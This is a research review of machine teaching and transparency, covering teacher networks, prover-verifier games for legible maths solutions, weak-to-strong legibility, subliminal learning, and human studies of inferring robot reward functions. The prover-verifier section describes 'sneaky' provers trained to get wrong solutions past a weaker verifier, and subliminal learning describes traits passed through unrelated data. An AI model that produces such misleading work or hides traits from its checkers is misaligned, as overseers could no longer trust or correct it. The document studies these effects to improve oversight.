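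People who saw the teacher's examples learned 18% of the concepts, compared with 8% for those who saw random examples. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores are low. Someone who decided each line by tossing a coin would get all five right about 3% of the time. Results varied widely in the teacher's group, where the best participant learned 70% of the concepts, while the best in the random group learned 20%. Since half of the random pairs came from a single peak, much of the teacher's advantage may come simply from always showing both peaks.

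Milli and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that many people expected one peak. Shown lines of length 8 and 16, people thought that 12 was very likely to belong, whereas the student network had been trained on concepts that always had two separate peaks. People also took the shortest and longest lines as the limits of a single range in the widget experiment, where this was correct. This expectation may not fully explain the result, though. In four of the ten concepts, the peaks were neighbouring lengths, such as 4 and 8, with no test line between them, so a person who expected a single range could still have answered correctly.

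The other test used the pictures of shapes and had 80 participants. Half saw two random examples of each of ten concepts, and half saw the teacher's two. Everyone then judged whether four new pictures per concept belonged to it, and two of them did. The teacher's group got 76% right and the random group 71%, which was also a significant difference. Guessing would give 50%. Here Milli and colleagues thought people paid too much attention to colour.

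In both tests, the student network was an imperfect model of a human learner. It had been trained on the right kind of concepts, but people also brought their own ideas, as they did with the machine that lit up for certain blocks. Freezing the student prevents the two networks from developing a private code, but does not make the student think like a person. No participants saw the jointly trained teacher's examples, so the tests compare the method only with random examples, not with a private code.

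The study bears only indirectly on how to make a model transparent. People learned which lines or pictures belonged to a concept, which is a fact about the task's invented world. Nobody asked them to predict what either network would do, so the study has no measure of fidelity. The experiments do show that the way a network is trained can determine whether its messages make sense to outsiders.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

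A later project at OpenAI applied a similar idea to language models. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model, the prover, to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. They call a solution legible if a reader can tell whether it is right.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) first describes training a prover without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct answers. The prover's solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still mostly correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as with solutions from less heavily trained versions.

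The remedy alternates between two phases over several rounds. In the first phase, the verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. It then stays fixed while the prover trains against it. Each time, the prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns its reward with correct solutions that score well, and a sneaky one with incorrect solutions that score well. For most of the experiments, the reward was

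R = s · V′ if V′ > 0, and R = −1 otherwise.

V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in a batch of solutions to the same problem. The sign s is +1 if the solution suits the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and −1 otherwise. The next round's verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, which makes the same tricks less likely to work again.

In each prover phase, a strong network learns to communicate with a weaker one that stays fixed, much as in the second step of the earlier method. The sneaky prover is a further obstacle to private codes. If a meaningless phrase came to signal "this solution is correct", the sneaky prover could use it too, and the next verifier would learn to ignore it. That may be why extra rounds helped here but not with the networks that taught rectangles.

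The game has two theoretical requirements. Completeness means the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means no prover of the same type can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution. Kirchner and colleagues proved that if the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and the verifier commits to its strategy first, both requirements hold exactly when the game is in equilibrium. Real language models meet them only approximately.

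The main human test had 75 participants, who gave 15,983 judgements after four people were excluded because their answers were no better than chance. They had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, these solutions were only as legible as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths, but they were far more often correct.

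In a smaller pilot study of the sneaky solutions, people became worse at spotting the errors in later rounds. This evidence is weaker because only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result.

The method depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, the prover produced nonsense. When asked the age of somebody's father, it wrote repeatedly that it would introduce some useful notation, then concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the answers were good but the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, and that a prover can predict the mistakes of a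 verifier too similar to itself. They could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause in either case.

If helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, a verifier can also learn to score the style instead of the mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small network to predict whether a solution came from the helpful or the sneaky role. By the end of the first round its predictions were almost perfect, but in the last round they were no better than chance. Under an alternative reward that put the role ahead of the verifier's score, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

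### The price of being readable

Training for legibility limited the prover's accuracy. It reached about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, so it made about half of the possible improvement. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax and suggest avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution.

Kim and Lee (2026) carried out this plan with smaller models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver to be correct, froze it, and trained a translator to keep the solver's answer but rewrite its work in a form that a verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, the translator 56.9%, and a single prover trained in roughly the original way 22.3%. Part of that gap may be because the single prover had to write its proof without reasoning beforehand. Kim and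 Lee did not test the translations on people, but observed that they generally became shorter and more structured.

Such a translation is a post hoc explanation, and the solver may have reached its answer differently. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability, the attempt to account for the model's own reasoning, right or wrong. Someone who reads a legible solution can judge whether that answer is correct, but may learn little about how the model works or what it will do next.

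Prover-verifier games have so far been used mainly for training, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead measured how readable existing models are to weaker ones. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces, the text that a model generates before it answers, from 12 open-weight models. They then gave two weaker models progressively longer opening portions of the traces and recorded how often each model could finish the problem correctly.

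The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh on this measure. It solved 81% of the problems, but its short traces left out much that a weaker model needed. Overall, accuracy and usefulness had only a weak negative correlation (−0.39), with clear exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the three most accurate models, came first, with long and repetitive traces. Traces that helped weaker models finish a maths problem were also easier for them to check for errors. This did not hold for graduate-level science questions once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for trace length, probably because the weaker models lacked the necessary facts. The researchers did not test whether people found the same traces helpful.

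Networks can also pass on information that people cannot see. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes one such effect, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. For example, a teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers that have nothing to do with cats. A student model trained on these numbers sometimes takes on the obsession, even answering with "Purrfect!" The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that saves computation by adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

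Because the teacher and student were trained separately, this is not a private code in the sense used above, but it shows that separate training does not guarantee that people can tell what the examples teach. In the rectangle game, the frozen student had learned from random points whose meaning anyone could understand, and the teacher had to choose examples that suited that student.

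## A self-driving car that shows passengers what it values

The teacher network that Milli and colleagues trained conveyed facts about invented worlds, but examples can also teach people what a machine will do. Suppose a self-driving car has to move into the right-hand lane before a turn, and another car is already there. The self-driving car brakes sharply and merges behind it. This may alarm a passenger who doesn't know that the car drives cautiously. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to prepare people for such moments by showing them a few well-chosen scenes of a simulated car.

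### What a merge reveals

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, picks an action in each situation. A car meets far too many situations for anyone to list its policy in full. But the policy often follows from something much shorter, a reward function, which is the scoring rule that the policy tries to maximise. Huang and colleagues gave their car a reward function with five features: closeness to the other car, changes of speed, departure from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. The score for a drive is a weighted sum,

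R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ₅φ₅,

where each φ is the amount of one feature and each θ is its weight. The weights determine the driving style. A car with a heavy penalty for closeness drives cautiously, and a car with a light one cuts in.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well. Robots usually use the inverse method to learn what people want. Huang and colleagues reversed the roles by assuming that passengers who watch a car drive infer its reward function in a similar way.

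A simplified version with two features shows what a passenger could infer. Let a be the penalty for each unit of closeness and b the penalty for each unit of speed change. In a moderate gap, merging in front has a total penalty of 3a + b, because the car comes close to the other one but hardly changes speed. Merging behind has a penalty of a + 4b. If the car merges in front, then 3a + b must be less than a + 4b, so a is less than 1.5b. In a tighter gap, the penalty for merging in front might rise to 6a + b while the penalty for merging behind stays the same. If the car now merges behind, a must be more than 0.6b. Together, the two examples place a between 0.6b and 1.5b, much as one example on each side of the boundary narrows down its position in the row of black and white points.

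If the right-hand lane is empty, the penalty for driving close to other cars doesn't apply, so cautious and aggressive cars merge in the same way and the passenger learns nothing about *a*.

Even the best examples can't reveal the absolute size of a and b, because doubling both would never change what the car does. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty with inverse reinforcement learning, since several reward functions can have the same best policy. This ambiguity matters little to a passenger, who needs only a rough sense of the trade-offs to predict what the car will do.

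### Choosing which traffic to show

The car always takes the path that scores best under its reward function, so the teacher cannot make it behave in a more instructive way. The teacher can only choose the environment, meaning the car's goal and the position and speed of the other car. It looks for the environments that give the learner the most belief in the true weights, θ*:

choose E₁, …, Eₙ to maximise P_learner(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ).

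Here ξ₁ is the path that the car takes in environment E₁, and so on. The learner starts with 1,000 candidate sets of weights, all equally likely, and revises these beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P_learner(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · … · P(ξₙ | θ).

This learner is more literal than the one in the rectangle game. It infers which weights would make the car drive like this, but doesn't take into account why a helpful teacher picked this scene.

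Comparing every sequence of environments would be impractical, so the teacher adds one at a time. At each step it picks the environment that most raises the learner's belief in θ*, and it stops after ten or when no further example helps. Huang and colleagues show that this shortcut comes close to the best sequence for a learner that only rules candidates out. An example rules out the same candidates whenever it appears, so showing it later never eliminates more of them.

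### One exact learner and five approximate ones

The term P(ξ | θ) models the learner. It is how likely the learner thinks path ξ would be if the car had weights θ. An exact learner sets this to 1 if ξ is the best path for those weights and to 0 if any other path would score higher. Such a learner needs only one example, because the teacher found an environment in which every wrong candidate for θ would have produced a slightly different path.

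People cannot make such fine distinctions, so Huang and colleagues also modelled learners who tolerate some distance d between the path they see and the path that a candidate set of weights would have produced. One kind of learner eliminates a candidate only if d is greater than a threshold τ. Another kind multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(−λd), where λ sets how strongly distance counts. If τ and λ are both 1, the eliminating learner keeps a candidate at distance 0.5 and drops one at distance 3. For the other learner, those candidates keep 61% and 5% of their probability, respectively, before rescaling.

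The distance can be the difference in reward between two paths, for a learner who cannot tell which scores slightly better. It can be the average physical gap between the paths, for a learner who confuses paths that look alike. Or it can depend only on the type of manoeuvre, for a learner who treats all merges in front of another car as the same. Here the distance is either zero or infinite, so elimination and reweighting give the same result, which leaves five approximate models.

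Huang and colleagues chose the values of τ and λ that produced the longest lessons while still raising the learner's belief in θ* by at least 0.1 after the first example. They reasoned that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two. They did not measure τ or λ in people.

### What people could predict

The simulated road had three lanes and one other car. Varying that car's lane, distance and speed, along with the self-driving car's goal, gave 21,216 possible environments. In two-thirds of them, according to Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, a doctoral thesis that extends the study, the car could reach its goal without interacting with the other one. The remaining environments fell into three classes, each with two possible manoeuvres:

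| Situation | One manoeuvre | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Merging into an occupied lane | Speed up and merge in front | Slow down and merge behind |
| A car ahead in the same lane | Stay behind it | Change lanes and pass |
| A car close behind | Speed up | Change lanes |

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 161, after excluding those who could not say what the car's two possible goals were. Each person watched one of six lessons, designed for the exact learner or for one of the five approximate ones. The test had six new environments, one for each manoeuvre in the table. In each, participants chose which of four possible paths best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A right answer earned points equal to the confidence rating, and a wrong answer lost the same number. Someone who guessed would be right a quarter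 of the time and score below zero on average.

The score is a form of fidelity, but everyone who took the test had seen the car drive, so the study does not show how well people could have done from their general ideas about driving alone.

The number of examples in a lesson had almost no correlation with performance (0.03). Learner models based on the physical distance between paths did best and those based on reward did worst, though the differences fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). There was no clear difference between models that eliminated candidates and models that reweighted them.

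Most of the approximate models did little better than the exact one. The best, which combined path distance with elimination, did significantly better (p = 0.025), but Huang and colleagues chose it from five models after seeing the results, which makes it more likely that the result was due to chance.

Huang and colleagues then compared the lessons with no teaching. Another 33 people, of whom they kept 28, saw the car in eight random environments, as many as in the longest lesson, as if they had ridden along. To avoid an unusually good or bad draw, the researchers generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how much each would teach an exact learner, and used the middle one. The best approximate model scored higher than these random examples, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The lesson for the exact learner appeared to do worse than random.

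### The manoeuvre people had not seen

A closer look at the answers showed a pattern that none of the learner models had predicted. People did well on a manoeuvre if the lesson had included it. If the lesson had included only the opposite manoeuvre, they did worse than if it had included neither. Someone who had watched the car merge in front of others tended to think it would always do so.

Huang and colleagues turned this into a count of helpful examples. A lesson that shows a manoeuvre three times has a count of 3 for that manoeuvre, and a lesson that shows only the opposite manoeuvre three times has a count of −3. Across lessons and test questions, the count had a correlation of 0.83 with average performance. They devised the count after seeing the data, and it predicts group averages, which vary less than individual answers. The correlation therefore probably overstates how well the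 count would predict one person's performance.

A learner who only inferred rewards would not make this mistake. In the two-feature example, a merge in front in the moderate gap shows that a is less than 1.5b. Many such cars, those with a above 0.6b, would brake in the tighter gap. People seem to have learned a habit, "this car cuts in", instead of the trade-off the theory predicted they would learn.

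The finding also suggests that the exact learner's lesson may have done badly because it lacked variety, rather than because people's inferences were imprecise. Its single scene could show only one manoeuvre, so it left people unprepared for at least five of the six test questions.

The remedy was to add coverage of the missing manoeuvres. The teacher chooses examples as before until no environment raises the learner's belief by much, then adds the most informative scenes that show those manoeuvres. Huang and colleagues tested this lesson against eight random scenes, one from each type of manoeuvre, including two types that did not involve the other car. They recruited 63 people for these two groups and kept 53.

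The lesson that combined coverage with the best learner model had the highest score and beat the original random examples (p = 0.049). Random scenes with coverage did not significantly beat them (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues conclude that a lesson needs both coverage and a good learner model. The evidence for this is thin because they did not correct for multiple tests, and a standard correction for the three comparisons with random examples would require p to be below about 0.017. Also, the fact that only one of these two lessons beat random examples does not prove that it is better than the other.

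### Remembering as well as inferring

*Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of the study, acknowledges that the original learner models did not fully capture how people extrapolate, and proposes a stronger one. The new model, detailed in Huang's thesis, adds memory. The learner recalls how the car handled earlier merges and expects it to handle a new one similarly. The learner also infers the car's reward function, and considers a path likely only if both memory and inference support it.

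Huang checked the models against the confidence ratings from the experiments. Reward inference alone had correlations of 0.34 to 0.40 with people's ratings, depending on how the model measured distance, and memory alone had a correlation of 0.40. The combined versions reached 0.40 to 0.61. This supports the idea that people both infer rewards and rely on memory, but the ratings came from the same experiments that had suggested that idea. Huang also did not show that a lesson designed for the combined learner teaches people better.

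A learner may also overlook some of what the car takes into account. Huang simulated learners who ignored either changes of speed or turning, and they learned much less from the teaching examples. The car's path often made no sense to them, because in half of the examples a car that did not care about the ignored feature would have taken a different path. An exact learner who saw such an example would rule out the correct weights for the features it did notice. Learners who considered an extra, irrelevant feature did about as well as those who considered the right ones.

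The simulated learners that ignored changes of speed responded to the different lessons much as the human participants had. Huang suggests that people may have overlooked sharp braking because they watched it on a screen and could not feel it.

### Do people infer rewards or copy?

People seem to rely on reward inference more in some tasks than in others. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) chose sets of examples for learners who infer a reward function and for learners who copy what the agent did in similar situations. They showed each of 147 people one set and asked them to predict nine further actions.

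In one task, the agent used six blood readings to choose drugs for simulated HIV patients, with the medical names disguised. Participants predicted 45% of its actions correctly after seeing examples meant for people who copy from similar cases, and 33% after seeing examples meant for people who infer a reward, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked afterwards how they had decided, 78% of participants described copying from similar cases, and only one described inferring a reward.

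The other task used a grid of coloured tiles in which some colours were worth more than others. When participants explained their approach, 27% described inferring rewards, 15% described copying, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Participants did about equally well with either set of examples, scoring 38% and 37%, where guessing would give 20%. But those who described inferring rewards got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described copying. Some participants thought that the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions had told them that only colour mattered. They were reasoning about the wrong feature, as in Huang's simulations.

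In a more recent study, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), participants took a course that taught them how two simulated robots moved around a grid, tested them, and corrected their mistakes. In the taxi task, a robot delivering a package had to choose between crossing mud and taking a longer route. Narayan disguised the mud as yellow squares so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about mud.

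Of the 39 participants, 25 had to explain their answers in writing as they went along. Fifteen of them wrote mostly about costs and trade-offs, and only two wrote mostly about copying earlier examples. The others tended to restate the task or say how confident they felt. Those who wrote about trade-offs generally predicted the robots best.

Both studies found that people who reason about rewards make better predictions about an agent moving around a grid. Neither shows that the reasoning causes the better predictions, since someone who already understands the agent will find it easier to describe its trade-offs. The groups were also small, and Narayan found no significant difference between the teaching methods compared.

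Researchers continue to design lessons for learners who infer rewards. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, includes a Bayesian method for choosing demonstrations that summarise a policy. But people watching a robot may wonder about more than its rewards. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) asked people what they inferred from watching simulated robots that were still learning, including one that cleaned a room without breaking the furniture. Their answers covered the robots' goals, what the robots knew, and how they made decisions and learned. The models that Huang and colleagues used cannot represent a robot's ignorance, because they assume that the robot always acts optimally for its reward function.

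That assumption also limits which machines the method can explain. Huang points out that a policy trained by reinforcement learning may not be optimal for any reward function. For such policies, the thesis uses a different method, which picks important moments without modelling how the learner infers rewards.

### Driving styles on real roads

Huang imagined a car with a dial that runs from defensive to efficient driving, and suggested showing passengers chosen scenes to explain what each setting means. Tesla's driver-assistance system now has a similar choice of profiles, from "Chill" to "Assertive". *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), an interview study, found that drivers develop their own theories of how the profiles differ. One driver thought the more aggressive driving was more human, because people also roll through stop signs. Another found "Chill" far too conservative.

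Drivers also read intentions into a car's hesitation. One described the car as trying to figure out which way to go at complex junctions. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), a participant who met an automated car in a driving experiment similarly said that it "didn't know what he wanted to do". These remarks show that people readily explain a car's movements by what they think it wants, but not whether their explanations help them predict its next move.

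## Robots that test their pupils and correct them

Huang and colleagues planned each lesson before it began, so a passenger who misunderstood an early scene got no help. A human tutor would ask a question, notice the mistake and explain again. Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons at Carnegie Mellon University also began with lessons planned in advance, but when these gave mixed results, they added similar tests and corrections to their robot teacher.

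### What a detour around mud reveals

Their main example is the package-delivery task that Narayan later borrowed. The robot loses 1 point for each action, such as moving one square, and 3 points for each muddy square it crosses. The learner knows that mud and actions may affect the score, but has to infer by how much from the robot's routes.

Suppose there is a muddy square on the direct route, and avoiding it takes two extra actions. The robot goes around, because it loses 2 points for the extra actions and would lose 3 for crossing the mud. A learner can conclude that crossing a muddy square is at least as bad as taking two extra actions. The next scene has two muddy squares, and the detour takes four extra actions. This time the robot goes straight through, so crossing a muddy square is at most as bad as taking four extra actions. (The direct route must cross only one of the squares,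 since crossing both would lose 6 points and the robot would take the detour.) Together, the demonstrations show that crossing a muddy square is as bad as taking between two and four extra actions.

In general, a demonstration rules out reward functions by comparing the robot's route with an alternative:

w · (μ_robot − μ_alternative) ≥ 0.

Here w is the list of reward weights, and each μ lists how much of each feature a route contains. In the first scene, the robot's route crosses one fewer muddy square than the direct route but takes two more actions. The difference is (−1, 2), which gives −w_mud + 2w_action ≥ 0. If w_action is −1, then w_mud is at most −2.

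The fewer reward functions a demonstration leaves possible, the more a learner who reasons perfectly can learn from it. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, realised that the same measure could predict how hard a test would be. If only a few reward functions lead to a particular route, someone with a slightly wrong idea of the robot's reward weights will probably predict a different one. In their experiments, people predicted the robot's route correctly in 89% of the tests rated easy, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones.

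### Easy demonstrations before hard ones

Scaffolding is the support a teacher gives a learner who cannot yet manage a task alone, for example by simplifying it at first. Lee and colleagues used it by starting with demonstrations that ruled out little and moving to ones that ruled out more. They also chose uncluttered scenes, each like the one before except for the detail that changed the robot's route, such as an extra muddy square.

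In tests of these ideas, 162 people learned about robots in three small grid worlds. In one study, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations in each world. Those who saw the most informative ones got 61% of the tests right, compared with 67% for those who saw the least informative ones. The difference was not significant, but the theory predicts the opposite. People also tended to rate demonstrations as less informative when, in theory, they contained more information.

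The other study had 108 participants, who saw five demonstrations in each world. They scored almost the same whether the demonstrations went from easy to hard or from hard to easy. People who saw only highly informative demonstrations did better on the hard tests than those who went from easy to hard (46% against 34%), but no better overall. Simple, similar scenes also led to better scores on hard tests than cluttered, dissimilar ones (45% against 31%).

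As in Lage and colleagues' experiments, some participants described inferring rewards and others described copying. About two-thirds of the relevant comments from people who had seen five demonstrations were about inferring rewards, compared with about a third from those who had seen two or three.

### Demonstrations the learner would get wrong

Lee and colleagues suspected that their measure of informativeness compared the robot's route with the wrong alternatives. Each alternative changed one action on the route and then followed the best route from there. This can produce a route that first avoids the mud and later goes through it, which makes no sense under any reward function. Someone who has just seen the robot avoid mud is more likely to expect it to go all the way around the two muddy squares. The second demonstration is informative because it contradicts that expectation.

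In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) chose demonstrations by predicting what the learner would wrongly expect. Their program samples from a range of reward weights that the learner might attribute to the robot. For each sample, it works out the route the learner would expect in every possible scene and compares it with the robot's actual route. It then shows the demonstration that would rule out most of the range, updates the range and repeats.

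They also tried a new form of scaffolding that introduces a few features at a time. For example, the delivery robot gains points at a recharging station, so a lesson might first compare mud with actions, then recharging with actions, and finally all three.

The analysis covered 212 of the study's 216 participants. Choosing demonstrations based on the learner's expectations made no significant difference to the overall score. It raised the score on hard tests from 37% to 44%, but lowered the score on easy tests from 90% to 83%. People also found that these lessons took more effort, and they replayed the demonstrations more often.

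The loss on easy tests came entirely from people who saw all the features at once. They scored 75%, while those whose lessons also introduced features gradually scored 91%, as good as either group taught by the older method. This suggests that surprising demonstrations work better when they concern only a few features. The evidence is mixed, however, because introducing features gradually had no significant effect across the whole study.

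In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) reinterpret the 2022 result as better understanding of concepts taught later in the lesson and worse understanding of those taught earlier. This is an interpretation because the 2022 study sorted its tests by difficulty, not by when the lesson covered each concept. The interpretation suggested that the lessons had moved on before people understood the basics, which a teacher can find out only by testing them.

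### Lesson, test and correction

The 2024 method is called closed-loop teaching because the learner's answers affect what the teacher does next. A lesson covers a few related facts, such as the lower and upper limits on the penalty for crossing mud. After the demonstrations, the learner has to draw the robot's route in a new scene that looks different and contains distracting clutter.

If the answer is right, the program moves on to the next lesson. If it is wrong, the learner sees the correct route for comparison, followed by a simple demonstration of the fact they missed, and takes another test. A learner who fails again gets only tests and corrections until they answer correctly. This draws on the testing effect, a finding from psychology that answering questions helps people learn, in addition to showing what they know.

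To choose suitable examples, the program tracks what the learner probably believes. It uses a particle filter, a set of guesses that each have a probability. Each guess, or particle, is a complete set of reward weights that the learner might have in mind. A demonstration favours all the guesses that agree with it equally, and makes the others less probable the further they are from agreeing. When the learner gets a test wrong, the program updates the guesses in the same way, but favours those that would explain the wrong answer.

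Suppose, for example, that the only guesses are that the penalty for mud equals the penalty for one, three or five actions. Suppose also that the program divides a guess's probability by ten for each action by which the guess misses a limit, then rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1.

| Event | Mud costs 1 | Mud costs 3 | Mud costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Robot makes a two-action detour (mud costs at least 2) | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
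| Robot goes through mud to avoid a four-action detour (mud costs at most 4) | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| In a test, the learner wrongly predicts a four-action detour (learner thinks mud costs at least 4) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After the demonstrations, the program estimates that the learner has probably understood. The learner's wrong answer makes it just as likely that they think mud counts as five actions, so another demonstration of the upper limit would be useful. A model that only eliminated guesses would have ruled out the five-action guess after the second demonstration and could not have restored it.

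The real program uses many more guesses. When a few of them hold most of the probability, it draws a new set that favours those few. If an answer contradicts nearly all the guesses, it resets the filter. Huang and colleagues' learner model, by contrast, kept the same list of candidates throughout.

### What testing and correction achieved

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They excluded one person who passed every test during the lessons, and so never needed extra help, and another who needed an unusually large number of attempts. This left 68 people in each of three groups. One group saw only demonstrations, another also took tests with feedback, and the third had the full loop, which added extra demonstrations and retests.

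All participants learned about the delivery robot and a robot that could pick up a skateboard. The skateboard task was harder because riding lowers the penalty for each move, but fetching the skateboard may add moves. As in Narayan's study, coloured shapes stood for mud and other features. Afterwards, participants predicted the robot's route in six new scenes per task.

The main measure was regret, which is how much less reward a person's predicted route earns than the robot's best one. A perfect prediction has zero regret, and in the delivery task a single unnecessary action adds about 0.21. The results for each task come from Lee's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024).

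| Teaching method | Regret overall | Delivery | Skateboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Demonstrations, tests and feedback | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Full loop | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027), mainly because of the skateboard task. The group that had tests and feedback without the extra help did not differ significantly from either of the others. The study therefore supports the full loop as a whole, but doesn't show that the extra demonstrations and retests improve on ordinary feedback. In the delivery task, the two groups had the same average.

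For each task, the three courses had the same median length (11 demonstrations and tests for delivery, 22 for the skateboard), so longer teaching does not explain the full loop's advantage. To match the lengths, though, Lee and colleagues had to run the full-loop group first, and people recruited at different times may differ in other ways. Lee also reports no significant result when answers were scored simply as right or wrong. People taught with the full loop seem to have made milder mistakes, but the study cannot show whether they also made fewer.

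People did not notice the benefit. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the robot. In the skateboard task, people who had tests and feedback without the extra help gave their course lower usability ratings than people who saw only demonstrations gave theirs. Some of them wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

Lee also asked participants to guess the reward weights. Even with the full loop, only 40 of the 68 people knew which features gained the delivery robot points and which lost them, and 37 did for the skateboard robot. Lee takes this as further evidence that people do not work out reward functions the way the learner model assumes.

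### Telling people the reward function

A robot could also state its reward weights directly. Lee compared this with the full loop and with a combination of the two, again with 68 people per group. Those who received the weights could see them throughout the test, so they didn't have to remember them. According to the theory behind the lessons, they had all they needed to work out the robot's route.

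People who saw only the weights made much worse predictions, with an average regret of 0.66, compared with 0.24 for the full loop and 0.22 for the combination. In the skateboard task, their regret was 1.07, about three times that of the other two groups. Knowing a robot's weights is evidently not enough to predict its behaviour, because a person also has to compare the possible routes. But the weights-only group had not practised such problems, which may explain part of the gap.

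These people nevertheless rated their understanding higher before the test, at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for people taught with the full loop. A teacher who relied on such ratings would have stopped teaching too early with the group that understood the robot least.

The thesis describes this as a new study of 204 people, but the full-loop group's averages fit the overall results of both studies exactly. Lee therefore appears to have reused the earlier group, in which case people were not randomly assigned between it and the other two groups. The gap in regret is probably too large to be explained by the lack of random assignment.

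### Showing the robot's mistakes

School pupils sometimes learn from an erroneous example, which is a worked solution containing an error that they have to find and correct. Narayan tried this with robot behaviour, adding erroneous examples to the version of the course with tests and feedback. In each test, one group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then drew and explained the right one. A second group drew the route and explained their reasoning, and a control group only drew it. The wrong routes were based on mistakes that people in Lee and colleagues' study often made.

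In schools, students often benefit from erroneous examples only after a delay, so Narayan tested people immediately and again 24 to 36 hours later. Thirty of the 39 participants returned. None of the study's six hypotheses was supported. These hypotheses concerned the number of correct routes, regret, how both changed by the second test, whether people felt the tests improved their understanding, and how taxing they found the course.

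The study provides little evidence either way on whether wrong examples and written explanations improve retention, although the abstract of the thesis, dated May 2025, reports that they did. The two groups that received them got slightly more routes right on the second test than on the first, while the control group got slightly fewer. But the differences between groups were far from significant (p = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for regret), and only eight to twelve people per group came back. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

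The evidence of lasting benefits is better when people learn to teach robots. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) studied 20 novices and found that robots still learned more from those trained two months earlier than from those who had not been trained. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) also found that guidance based on machine teaching helped novices teach robots new skills.

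### Letting learners ask

A system can find out what learners have missed by testing them or by letting them choose the examples themselves. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, built a system in which people could set up a scene and ask what the robot would do there. People may not think to ask about situations they have wrongly taken for granted, so Qian and Unhelkar combined these requests with examples chosen by a program.

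Twenty-four people each learned about three simulated robots, one for rescue work, one that moved through a room and one that sorted recycling. They could see 25 steps of each robot's behaviour. They learned about each robot through a different method: examples chosen by Huang and colleagues' method, examples they requested themselves, or a mixture of examples they requested and examples chosen by Qian and Unhelkar's own program. They then predicted the robot's action in 20 situations.

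People scored higher with the mixture than with Huang and colleagues' examples for all three robots, with the largest gap for the recycling robot (90% against 68%). Requests alone did about as well as the mixture. However, the three methods did not differ significantly in test scores (p = 0.17) or in how well people ranked the robots' goals (p = 0.22). They differed significantly only in people's ratings of the learning experience, and only barely (p = 0.049).

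The comparison also favoured requests because someone making them could ask about 25 separate situations. The program showed its examples in runs of five consecutive steps, so 25 steps covered only five scenes. Any advantage of requests might therefore come from seeing more variety, which also mattered in the driving study, rather than from being able to choose.

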